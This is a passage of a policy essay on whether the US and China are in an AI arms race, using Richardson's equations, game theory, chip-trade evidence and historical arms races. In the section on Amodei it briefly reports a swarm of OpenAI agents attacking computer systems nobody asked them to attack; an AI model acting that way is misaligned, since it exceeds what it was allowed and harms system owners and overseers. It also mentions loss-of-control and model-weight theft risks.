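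Suppose both sides have a = 1, g = 1 and k = 0.5, and both start with no arms. Each arms to a level of 1 in the first period, then 1.5, then 1.75, and they settle at 2, where the push from the rival's arms and the grievance (0.5 × 2 + 1) equals the burden (1 × 2). Two identical sides settle at g divided by (a − k), so with k = 0.9 they settle at 10. With k = 1 they add one unit every period and never stop, and with a higher k they add more each time.

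Doubling g doubles the level at which identical sides settle, from 2 to 4 in the first case and from 10 to 20 in the second. A small rise in k can have a far larger effect, depending on where k starts. Raising k from 0.5 to 0.6 lifts the level only from 2 to 2.5, but raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts the level from 5 to 10. A much smaller change can therefore cause a large build-up between two rivals that already react strongly to each other than between two that react weakly.

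A grievance on one side also raises the other side's arms. If only one side's grievance doubles, with k at 0.5, that side settles at about 3.3 and its rival at about 2.7, a third more than before, even though the rival has no new grievance. The worry about securitisation is that hostile speeches in one country could work the same way, raising g there and perhaps raising k in both countries as each begins to watch the other more anxiously. Richardson's equations contain no term for speeches, so this is an illustration, not one of his findings.

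A runaway race needs both sides to react. When a = 1 for both, the product of their two values of k has to reach 1. If one side has a k of 1.5 and the other 0.5, the product is 0.75, and they settle at 10 and 6. If the second side ignores the first completely, it stays at 1 and the first stops at 2.5. So however strongly American politics reacts to China, the model produces no runaway race unless China reacts too.

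Nobody has measured k for AI, and it is not clear whether to count chips, researchers or the abilities of the best model as arms. The equations also describe a contest that can go on indefinitely, so game theory is a better tool for a race that somebody might win outright.

### Two games

In this hypothetical, two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Each number is the value one state places on an outcome, and the other state's values mirror these.

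| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 4 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 2 |

In this model, a state scores 4 if both states hold back, 3 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Its best choice depends on how far it trusts its rival. If p is the probability that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so restraint is the better choice when p is more than two-thirds. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. Either mutual restraint or mutual racing is stable once both states expect it.

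Now suppose that racing alone pays 5 instead of 3, because the winner would gain so much. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which is more than the 4p from holding back, whatever the probability p. Each state races whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 2 when they could have had 4 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust alone cannot solve it. The states would have to change the payoffs, for example by agreeing on penalties for racing.

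Much of the public argument for racing stresses how terrible it would be to lose. In these games, a greater fear of losing raises the level of trust that restraint requires. If holding back alone is worth −4 instead of 0, a state needs to be more than six-sevenths (about 86%) sure that its rival will hold back too. The greater fear does not turn a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma, because it leaves the reward for racing while the rival holds back unchanged. Alarming talk can therefore produce a race even when both sides would still prefer to avoid one.

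#### Which game is it?

Katzke and Futerman defend the trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage should find racing to build it unattractive. A system able to defeat a great power's armed forces would be disastrous if it escaped control. It would also give the few people in charge of it enough power to overthrow their own democracy, and rivals might attack to prevent its completion. A state that understood these risks would prefer that nobody built it.

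The payoffs they print do not quite match their argument. A state that holds back alone gets 2 and its racing rival gets 0, which would make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did. If those two numbers are swapped, the game is a trust dilemma, and restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will hold back is more than one-ninth. This threshold is far lower than two-thirds because they judge mutual restraint to be worth ten times as much as mutual racing.

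Their own example shows how a race could still happen. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. A government that cared only about survival would build. If inspections convinced it that China was not building, the 20% would shrink and restraint would become the safer choice. Katzke and Futerman therefore put their hopes in verification. They doubt that any promise or penalty could change the payoffs enough when a state believes its survival is at stake.

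Abraham and colleagues built a model that can produce either game. Two countries choose between steady and accelerated development, and accelerating means spending less on reducing risks. The first to reach AGI receives A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Acceleration by either country also imposes a loss, c, on both, which covers dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

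A country that accelerates alone improves its chance of winning by 0.5 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x) × (A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what the RAND researchers call a coordination game, which has the structure of the trust dilemma. If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80, or 16. With c at 10, a country that accelerates alone can expect 66, compared with 60 if both go steadily, so it accelerates. With c at 30, it can expect only 46, so it prefers to go steadily as long as the other does.

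Given their payoffs, a country should go steadily only if the chance that its rival will do the same exceeds the gain divided by the cost, which here is 16/30, or about 53%. If the rival is certain to accelerate, the country should accelerate too, however large the shared cost c is, because it will suffer that cost either way. This result depends on the assumption that one reckless country creates as much danger as two. If two created much more, going steadily could make sense even against a rival that accelerated.

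In a second version of the model, AGI may arrive in any of a long series of rounds, and countries earn ordinary returns from AI until it does. Steady development might bring better returns, for instance because rushed products cause accidents. If c is 10, accelerating alone is worth 6 more than restraint, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, then an advantage of about 0.7 per round in ordinary returns outweighs the temptation to accelerate. If the chance is 50%, the advantage has to be more than 6. Restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI seems closer. Another RAND researcher, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, extended similar games to include risks that accumulate before AGI arrives, such as misuse and misalignment, and concluded that these could create conditions for cooperation.

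Most of the disagreement comes down to how bad a catastrophe would be compared with how good winning would be. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma. If the rival holds back, a state that builds superintelligence wins the prize if it keeps control and causes a catastrophe if it does not. When catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, building alone stops being worthwhile once the risk of catastrophe passes 10%. The threshold is 1% when catastrophe is 99 times as bad, and 50% when the two are equal. A government that thinks the risk is negligible will see a prisoner's dilemma, and one that takes the risk seriously will probably see a trust dilemma, even though both may be looking at the same technology.

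#### Whose payoffs?

All these models treat a state as one person. A commenter on the LessWrong post objected that decision-makers may have different payoffs from everyone else. Someone who expects to die of old age might see superintelligence as a chance to live almost indefinitely, and accept a risk to humanity that most people would refuse. The post's author replied that government leaders probably do not reason this way yet, though the heads of AI companies might.

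The objection holds even without hopes of immortality, because a president can take credit for a victory and a company's owners can keep the profits while the whole population bears the risk. Citizens might have the payoffs of the first table while their leader values racing alone at 5. The country would then act as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, though most of its people were not. A government may therefore choose to race even when restraint is in the national interest.

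### Is China racing?

A race also needs at least two participants. Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they add that neither country has yet imposed the level of secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may be more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models. A country with that aim has less to fear from coming second, because it can profit from AI that others invented.

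Some evidence points the other way. Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. However, official language is a poor guide to Chinese goals. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September 2026 that Xi Jinping had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". Because Washington now uses that term for AI of any kind, Xi's agreement reveals almost nothing about what China is aiming for.

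A government could also race in secret, for example by gathering chips in existing industrial sites and forbidding its researchers to discuss the work. The lack of public signs is therefore weaker evidence against a race than it appears. But a serious attempt at superintelligence would probably need a great many advanced chips, and the trade in those leaves records.

#### What the chip trade shows

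The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and later tightened the controls. After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a powerful Nvidia processor used to train and run AI models. His administration relaxed its licensing policy in January 2026 and approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who knew that the official in charge of export controls had pressured staff to speed up approvals.

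Rendall and colleagues count the H200 decision as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced. A government that believed the next few months of AI development would decide the balance of world power would be unlikely to sell its rival the means to catch up. But the United States still bans sales of its most advanced chips, and it may have allowed sales of older ones to earn money and keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers while staying ahead. Nvidia's chief executive had also lobbied for months before the decision, which suggests that commercial interests mattered too.

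Washington then tightened the rules again on 16 November, targeting Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. Those data centres must now identify their end users, and sales of chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need additional licences (Tang 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Trump left for Asia to meet Xi on the same day. Their meeting in Shenzhen was friendly but left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). This looks more like bargaining over trade and security together than a single-minded race.

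China's conduct is more surprising. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found in July that H200 deliveries to China were still negligible even though more companies had American licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing was letting in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent, and that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. By November, several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each. Around 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Nvidia, which had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending on 25 October, stopped shipping them without explaining why.

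This is the best available evidence against a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. Chinese companies needed more and more computing power, and a government that expected the race to be decided within a year or two would have let the chips in. It is much weaker evidence against a longer technology race. Beijing wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, and it may have accepted slower progress in AI now so that Chinese chipmakers would have customers and could improve, which it could do only if it believed it had time.

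#### Does pressure provoke a race?

If the spiral model is right, American controls should have made China compete harder. Werner lists several steps China took after the controls began. It restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used to make chips. It also sped up development of its own chipmaking tools, changed its tax incentives to encourage research and, in May 2024, announced a $47.5 billion fund for its semiconductor industry.

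The timing only partly fits a reaction to the United States. The fund was the third round of state investment in chips within a decade, so China had been pursuing independence before the United States imposed the controls. American pressure may have made the effort larger or more urgent, though nobody can observe how much China would have spent without it. These measures also show a state securing its supply of an important industrial product, which is quite different from trying to build superintelligence before a rival does.

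The easing of controls in 2026 offers a second test. If pressure was driving the Chinese effort, easing it might have weakened that effort. Instead, Beijing limited imports of the newly available chips, and James describes Chinese chips as having taken over the home market by August. One explanation is that China would have pursued independence under any American policy. Another is that the controls showed Beijing how easily Washington could cut off its supply, and that risk remained because Washington could withdraw the licences. The new rule in November would have confirmed the risk.

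Neither of Jervis's models predicts this outcome very well. A rival that was only exploiting weakness would have taken the chips, and one that was only frightened should have welcomed the relief. The second explanation can reconcile the spiral model with the outcome, but it also implies that relaxing pressure is less likely to reverse a race. If fear of being cut off outlasts the policy that caused it, a rival will act on restraint only if that restraint is durable and hard to revoke.

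#### Military AI

The term "arms race" fits military uses of AI better. Autonomous drones and software that selects targets are military capabilities, and each army has reason to watch what the other is buying. The definition still requires evidence that each side is reacting to the other, which is hard to find because armed forces keep much of this work secret. A country may also buy drones because of what it saw in somebody else's war, rather than in reaction to a rival.

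Washington and Beijing already treat this part of the competition separately. After the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would limit how each side uses its systems, but not how many it builds or how capable they become. Compliance would also be hard to check, because the only difference between a weapon that waits for a person's approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting.

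## What past arms races and power shifts show about war

People have long disagreed about whether arms races make war more likely. Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary in 1914, wrote after the First World War that "great armaments lead inevitably to war". But Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson recount in *Arms Races in International Politics* (2016) that both Cold War superpowers concluded from the 1930s that a country that arms too little invites attack. Arms races could also accompany wars without causing or preventing them, because hostile states buy weapons and sometimes fight.

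### Counting races and wars

In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace tested whether serious disputes between great powers were more likely to become wars after an arms race. For each of 99 disputes, he calculated how fast each side's military had been growing beforehand and multiplied the two rates, so that a high score meant both sides had been arming quickly. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only three of the other 71.

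Critics soon pointed out that multiplying the two sides' growth rates can make a one-sided build-up look like a race. Growth of 40% on one side and 2.5% on the other gives the same product as 10% on both. Wallace also counted each pair of opposing countries in the world wars as a separate war, so a conflict between three great powers and four others could supply up to twelve "wars", even if a single crisis started them all. One of his pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when both had already been at war with other countries for years.

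Paul Diehl recoded the data in 1983, using disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970. Only about a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, and about three-quarters of the wars had no mutual build-up before them. In one of his tests, 3 of 13 disputes with a build-up became wars, compared with 9 of 73 without. If build-ups made no difference, we would expect about two wars from those 13 disputes, so the apparent effect is roughly one extra war.

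Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, combined rival measures of arms races with rival lists of disputes and found a link between arming and war in every combination. Removing the contested pairs of countries from the world wars made little difference. She also found that many of the races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as peaceful were between countries that fought each other within five years. The table compares the results of one of her tests with the earlier results.

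| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 19 |
| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 3.2 |

These figures contradict Grey's claim that war follows "inevitably". Even in Sample's test, about three-quarters of the disputes between states in an arms race ended without war. A threefold difference in the risk of war would still matter a great deal if arms races caused it.

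The link also depends on the period and the states involved. Sample (2002), in *The Outcomes of Military Buildups*, extended the work to smaller states and found that mutual build-ups raised the chance of war between two major states or two minor ones, but not between a major and a minor one. Among major states, the pattern disappeared after the Second World War, which is the most relevant result for the United States and China. Nuclear weapons are the obvious explanation, though the new alliances and international institutions that appeared at about the same time may also have contributed. Major states have also fought few wars since 1945, which makes any pattern hard to detect.

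### Do arms bring danger, or does danger bring arms?

The main difficulty with all the figures above is that arms and war may be correlated because states arm when they are in danger. A government that learns of a neighbour's plan to invade, for example, will buy tanks. If the invasion comes, the records will show a build-up followed by a war, although the tanks did nothing to cause it.

Wallace and Diehl only partly dealt with this problem. They compared disputes with other disputes, so every pair of states in their samples was already quarrelling, but some quarrels are much worse than others. *Military Buildups, War, and Realpolitik* (Sample 1998) also controlled for what the states were quarrelling about, their history of disputes, the burden of their defence spending and the balance of power between them, and the link remained strong. But statistical controls only work for what has been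 measured, and no dataset records how likely leaders privately thought war was.

A study that starts from disputes misses any arms race that deterred both sides from having one, so it cannot test deterrence fairly. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (*Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, 2005) therefore identified arms races independently of disputes, among pairs of rival states from 1816 to 1993. Rivals that raced had more disputes and more wars than rivals that did not. To check whether underlying hostility could explain both the arms and the fighting, they then used a model that treats the start of a dispute and its escalation to war as separate processes. They again found no sign that arms races deterred conflict.

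This is the best quantitative evidence against arms races, but it does not settle whether they cause war. *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* (2013) finds that races are most likely in rivalries over territory and soon after a new leader takes office. Sample found that disputes over territory are also much more likely than others to become wars. A territorial dispute could therefore cause both the race and the war. *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate* (Crescenzi and Diehl, 1998) called for tests that could distinguish a direct effect from an indirect or spurious one. A race might lead to war indirectly by strengthening politicians who favour force and later choose war.

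Nioutsikos, Travlos and Daskalopoulou point out that statistics can show that two countries armed at the same time, but not whether either armed because of the other. They think this is why the debate over arms races has stalled. Treating rivalry as a sign of motive helps little when a rivalry lasts for a century, as the one between Greece and the Ottoman Empire did, because something that hardly changes cannot explain why a build-up began in one decade and not another. They recommend using statistics to find promising cases and then searching the archives for evidence of motive.

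Benmelech and Monteiro (2025), in *Military Spending and War*, found a more reassuring result in data on 161 countries over 75 years. Countries that raised military spending had no more conflict in the following two or three years, and slightly less in the long run. Ten years after a 12% rise, the chance of conflict was lower by about 2% of its 26% average, or about half a percentage point. Benmelech and Monteiro argue that because countries tend to arm when they expect war, spending should look more dangerous than it is, so the real effect should be at least this favourable.

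Their result is weaker evidence about great powers than it seems. Most of the conflicts they counted were civil wars, and higher spending had no clear effect on direct conflict between pairs of states. The long-run decline also came from democracies; in autocracies, the same 12% rise went with a slightly higher risk. They measured each country's spending, which can rise without an arms race. Higher spending also made the wars that did happen deadlier, which matters for the risk of catastrophe.

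### Races that make a state safer

A country facing a well-armed enemy may have no better choice than to arm. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser (2004) asks whether a build-up is the best way for a state to protect itself. If it is, the danger comes from the state's situation, and arming is the right policy even if it provokes a war. Glaser calls an arms race suboptimal when the build-up is a poor match for the situation, which makes the state less safe and war unnecessarily likely.

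This distinction explains why a country cannot decide whether to race from statistics alone. Two build-ups can look identical in a table even though one saved a country from conquest and the other created an unnecessary enemy. The case for racing must also rest on facts about the rival. An American sprint to superintelligence would be easier to justify on Glaser's test if China were sprinting too and coming second meant subjugation. If China is mainly trying to spread AI through its economy, the same sprint could create the danger it was meant to prevent.

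### When power shifts

Arms races change the balance of power, but so do economic growth and new technology. A. F. K. Organski's power transition theory, set out in *World Politics* (1958), holds that the danger of war is greatest when a rising state that dislikes the existing order draws level with the state that dominates it. Many earlier scholars had believed that an equal balance between great powers kept the peace. In *The War Ledger* (1980), Organski and Jacek Kugler found major wars between the leading contenders only in periods when one was overtaking the other, and in only about half of those periods.

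In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that major wars are usually started by a strong military power that expects a deep and unavoidable decline. In a world of several great powers, such a state must be clearly stronger than each of the others before it will risk war, because it may have to fight more than one. If there are only two great powers, a near-equal might take the risk. Copeland's central example is Germany in 1914, which had Europe's most formidable army but feared that Russia's growth would soon leave it behind.

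Germany had similar worries in 1939, partly because of an arms race it had started. Britain, France and the Soviet Union all sped up their arms programmes after the Munich agreement of 1938. According to History News Network's *Do Arms Races Cause Wars?*, Hitler accepted in 1939 that his rivals' greater resources had turned the race against him, and he chose to risk a general war. Because his aims had been aggressive long before that, losing the race explains the timing of the war better than its cause.

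Graham Allison brought these ideas to a wide audience in *Destined for War* (2017). He called the danger Thucydides's Trap, after the Greek historian who blamed the Peloponnesian War on the rise of Athens and the fear this caused in Sparta. Allison listed 16 cases from the past 500 years in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and 12 of them ended in war.

Critics have mostly attacked Allison's choice of cases. Joseph Nye objected that it is unclear what counts as a case, noting that Britain, then the leading power, did not fight to stop Prussia from creating the German Empire. If a fuller search found eight more peaceful cases, the proportion ending in war would fall from three-quarters to a half. Nye also thought Allison had simplified the First World War, because Germany's fear of Russia mattered as well as Britain's fear of Germany. That would make 1914 better evidence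 for Copeland's argument than for one about a rising challenger.

Allison's list also lacks a comparison group. Great powers fought often in earlier centuries, and we can't tell how much power shifts added to the risk of war without knowing how often these states fought when power was not shifting. The two cases that began after 1945, the Cold War and the rise of a reunited Germany, stayed peaceful. Two cases are too few to prove that nuclear weapons prevented war, but they fit Sample's finding that the link between build-ups and war changed at about that time.

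### Britain and Germany, 1898 to 1914

Grand Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's. He expected a force that large to have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and thought Britain would then have to accept Germany as an equal world power. Seligmann (2016) explains in *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage?* that if Germany had 60 battleships, Britain would need at least 90 to be sure of winning, and Tirpitz thought Britain could neither pay for nor crew that many.

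Britain built more ships and kept making them bigger, faster and better armed, which also raised the price of each ship for Germany. Germany increased its building rate to three large ships a year in 1906 and four in 1908. The British government responded with a massive building programme after the "Navy Scare" of 1909, when politicians and newspapers suspected Germany of building ships in secret. It raised taxes to pay for the programme, even though this led to a constitutional crisis. 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) gives a final count of 45 modern battleships and battle cruisers for Britain and 26 for Germany, including those under construction. Germany had 58% of the British total, well short of the two-thirds Tirpitz had aimed for.

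Historians disagree about when Britain began to react. Seligmann says that British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century. 1914-1918-online says that France and Russia drove British warship building until well after 1906. The date affects how arms races are counted, because if the later one is right, the first years of the build-up were not yet a race. Both accounts agree that the competition was real by 1909.

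By then observers in both countries could see that Britain would win. But talks on limiting the fleets failed, including those held in Berlin in 1912 with the British war secretary, Richard Haldane. Britain wanted to preserve its superiority more cheaply, and Tirpitz could block any deal that did so. Shipbuilders, political parties, newspapers and navy leagues in both countries also had reasons to keep the contest going.

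According to 1914-1918-online, the naval race did not cause the decision for war in 1914, but it left Britain and Germany with less trust and less room for diplomacy. Losing the race added to German leaders' panic about Germany's place in the world, which helps to explain the risks they took that July. Nioutsikos and colleagues mention historical work that gives a more direct role to the race between Europe's armies. This is plausible, since the war began as a crisis among land powers. The naval race therefore seems to have contributed to the war, and to have done much of its harm after Britain had effectively won the race.

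By Glaser's test, Germany's naval programme looks suboptimal. Germany's most dangerous neighbours were land powers, and the fleet helped turn Britain into an enemy. Britain had a much better case for racing, because it was an island that depended on imported food.

### The United States and the Soviet Union

Only the United States had nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. The American stockpile then grew to a peak of about 31,000 warheads in the late 1960s, and the Soviet stockpile to a peak of about 40,000 in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union went through severe crises over Berlin and Cuba and supported opposing sides in wars elsewhere. Soviet pilots secretly fought Americans over Korea, but the two countries never openly went to war with each other.

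One explanation is deterrence. The economists Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito built a model in which some arms races lead to peace and some disarmament leads to war. If a surprise attack can destroy 90% of a country's missiles, a country with 20 has two left to retaliate with, while a country with 1,000 has 100. More missiles can therefore make an attack less tempting. *Arms Races and War Initiation* objects that the model depends on questionable assumptions about when leaders would launch a nuclear attack and what a nuclear war would be like.

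The other explanation for the absence of nuclear war is luck. Leaders in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 did not control everything their forces did, and both sides had false alarms. The absence of war is weaker evidence for deterrence than it may appear. Suppose the yearly risk of nuclear war was constant over the 42 years from the first Soviet test to the end of the Soviet Union. The chance of getting through the whole period without one would be 96% if the yearly risk was 0.1%, 66% if it was 1%, and 12% if it was 5%. The peaceful outcome is therefore good evidence against a yearly risk as high as 5%, but it barely helps distinguish 0.1% from 1%, and a yearly risk of 1% would be alarming over another century.

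Avoiding nuclear war during the Cold War may have required both deterrence and luck. Fear of retaliation gave leaders a strong reason to avoid deliberate war, but it could not rule out an accidental one. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev came to see the arms race as a danger. Reagan told an adviser in 1982 that the build-up could "only lead to Armageddon", and Mahnken and colleagues cite recent histories in which the dangers and cost of the race persuaded the two leaders to stop it. Their success also shows that an arms race can end without a war and without either side winning.

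### What carries over to AI

Losing the naval race to Britain added to German leaders' fear of decline rather than making them accept their position. An American lead in AI could affect China similarly. Under Copeland's theory, if China expected the United States to reach superintelligence first, it could come to see itself as the declining power, however quickly its economy was growing. An AI race alongside a dispute over Taiwan would also combine two of the conditions that Sample associates with war, an arms race and a territorial dispute, although the United States does not itself claim the island.

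Domestic pressure would probably also drive an AI race. Mahnken and colleagues describe three forces that can drive an arms race: new technology, interests within each country, and reactions to a rival. The first two would still operate in AI if Washington and Beijing were on friendly terms, because companies compete and investors want returns. In 1909 Parliament could have slowed Britain's side of the naval race by refusing money for ships. Congress can't slow AI development this way when private investors are paying for the data centres, so restraint would require regulation.

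The statistics apply less well to AI. They mostly measure growth in armed forces or military budgets, and private spending on AI appears in neither. Wallace's index could therefore give a low score to a contest that was about to transform the balance of power. Counting private spending could cause the opposite error, because much of it pays for products with no military purpose. AI is also hard to detect, as Hatz notes. Battleships were easier to observe because they took years to build in known shipyards, yet Britain still panicked about hidden ones.

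Speed may be the largest difference between past power shifts and one driven by AI. Organski described shifts that took decades, as countries industrialised and their populations grew. Tirpitz's challenge lasted 16 years, which gave Britain time to raise taxes, redesign its ships and pull ahead. An intelligence explosion might change the balance in months, before a rival could respond or the two sides could negotiate. If it also threatened the submarines and mobile missiles that make retaliation possible, the peace among major powers since 1945 would be a poor guide to what came next.

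## The temporary lead: what it could win and how long it could last

If AI could change the balance of power within months, any government would want to be ahead when it did. Supporters of an American lead argue that, as well as benefiting the United States, a clear lead would make the arrival of superintelligence safer for other countries too.

### The case for getting ahead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wants an alliance of democracies to hold a "healthy lead", mainly for safety. At a dangerous moment, the alliance could "cash in" part of the lead, for instance by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. Two governments that were nearly level could not do this, because each would fear that the other would use the pause to get ahead.

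The alliance could also use its lead to set terms for everyone else. Aschenbrenner models this on the nuclear non-proliferation system, in which the United States helped other countries with civilian nuclear power in exchange for their forgoing nuclear weapons, and backed the offer with its military strength. The history is less encouraging than he suggests. The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Moscow helped write, came in 1968, almost two decades after the monopoly ended.

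Others want a lead mainly because they fear a close race. Bill Drexel warned in a 2025 report for the Washington think tank CNAS that even near-equal AI capabilities would be hazardous, since the superpowers would probably lower their standards to outdo each other. In May 2026 Anthropic called for democracies to secure a "commanding lead" by 2028. It proposed tighter controls on chips, action against Chinese companies that copy American models, and faster adoption of AI in democratic countries.

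Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both to stay ahead and to slow down. In January 2025 he wrote that a temporary lead might become a durable one, because AI systems would eventually help to build better AI systems. By September 2026 he thought this had begun, and it worried him. That month he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes first having outside evaluators work inside AI companies, then agreeing limits among democracies, and finally trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

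Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects, according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026). He sees a Chinese lead as a grave danger because China might neglect safety or use AI-driven drones to dominate democracies. In November, he repeated in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he asked Washington to maintain export controls.

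### The case for getting there fast

Sarah Kreps, a contributor to RAND's collection of essays on the AGI race, defends moving quickly for a different reason. She thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are or what they intend. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union, each unsure of the other, went through repeated crises. Reaching AGI sooner would leave less time for governments to misjudge each other. She also expects AGI to help prevent such misjudgments by simulating how a blockade or a set of sanctions might escalate and giving rival governments similar forecasts.

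A shorter wait is safer only if hurrying does not make each year much more dangerous. Suppose a slow approach takes 20 years, with a 1% chance of war each year. The total risk is about 18%. If a fast approach takes five years, the total risk is about 14% at 3% a year, but about 23% at 5% a year. Kreps gives reasons to want a shorter wait, but Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who contributed to the same collection, gives reasons to expect a higher risk each year, since companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety and security.

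Kreps's argument also fits poorly with AGI realism. It requires that rivals can follow each other's progress, for example through published test results and the amount of computing power in use. Aschenbrenner wants American laboratories locked down so that China cannot learn what they are doing. A secret American sprint would have the speed Kreps recommends but lack the openness that is supposed to make speed safe. She concedes that a state betting on a temporary lead may resist openness.

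She also assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. If it is much closer, acceleration would remove fewer years of uncertainty. The uncertainty may also continue after AGI arrives. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) raises the possibility that AGI will emerge gradually and out of sight, in which case governments could keep guessing about each other for years after one of them had it.

### How large is the lead?

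The case for a lead depends on several premises:

- The lead is long enough to be useful.
- It survives theft, copying and the rival's own progress.
- It turns into military power, at least if the leader wants to impose terms on others.
- The leader spends it on safety.
- Rivals do not stop the leader first.

In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American AI was three to six months ahead of China's, according to The Star's *Bessent calls Anthropic's Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026). In written testimony to a House committee on China the same month, Yusuf Mahmood put the usual estimate at about seven months. Kyle Chan, who also gave written testimony, said "several months or more" and pointed to American leads on standard tests of mathematics, reasoning, programming and long tasks. At the end of October, *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026)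 still put the American lead in research at a few months.

These are rough estimates of how long Chinese developers take to match an American model. They are of little use for judging models that companies keep to themselves, and a single number can't show how the gap differs between uses. Bauschard points out that the United States could have the model that solves the hardest mathematical problem while China has AI working in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. What matters in a war is whether one side can do something that the other cannot counter, and a general ranking of models does not show that.

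A lead of a few months is far short of the two years that Aschenbrenner thought would allow a six-month pause. It is also too short to provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and the two countries would otherwise advance at the same pace. If American developers stop completely, China draws level in six months. If they advance at half of China's pace, it draws level in a year, and at three-quarters of China's pace, in two years. In every case, the Americans have delayed their own progress by only six months when China catches up. To delay longer without falling behind, the United States would need China to slow down as well, or some way of rebuilding its lead.

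### Theft, copying and computing power

A country can quickly lose a research lead if rivals steal or copy its work. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that security at American laboratories was so poor that China could easily steal their most important methods, or the weights of a finished model. With the weights of an AI that does AI research, China could start its own intelligence explosion, and it might finish first if it took fewer precautions. Brundage also found that leading companies were far from ready to stop skilled government hackers. Rivals can also copy a model without breaking in, by training a new model on its answers, which is called distillation. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China can take most of it by such methods.

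China can also catch up through its own work. In written answers to US Congress (2025), Anthropic said its tests of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, showed the American lead shrinking from 18 months to six. Anthropic described the narrowing as temporary. But the 2026 estimates are no higher than seven months, so if they are even roughly comparable with Anthropic's, the United States has not recovered the lead it had before R1.

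Computing power is harder to steal than ideas. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. If both countries had the same model, the United States could run about nine copies for every Chinese one. If China used half of its computing power for research and American laboratories together used the same amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much as China left for everything else (8.5 divided by 0.5).

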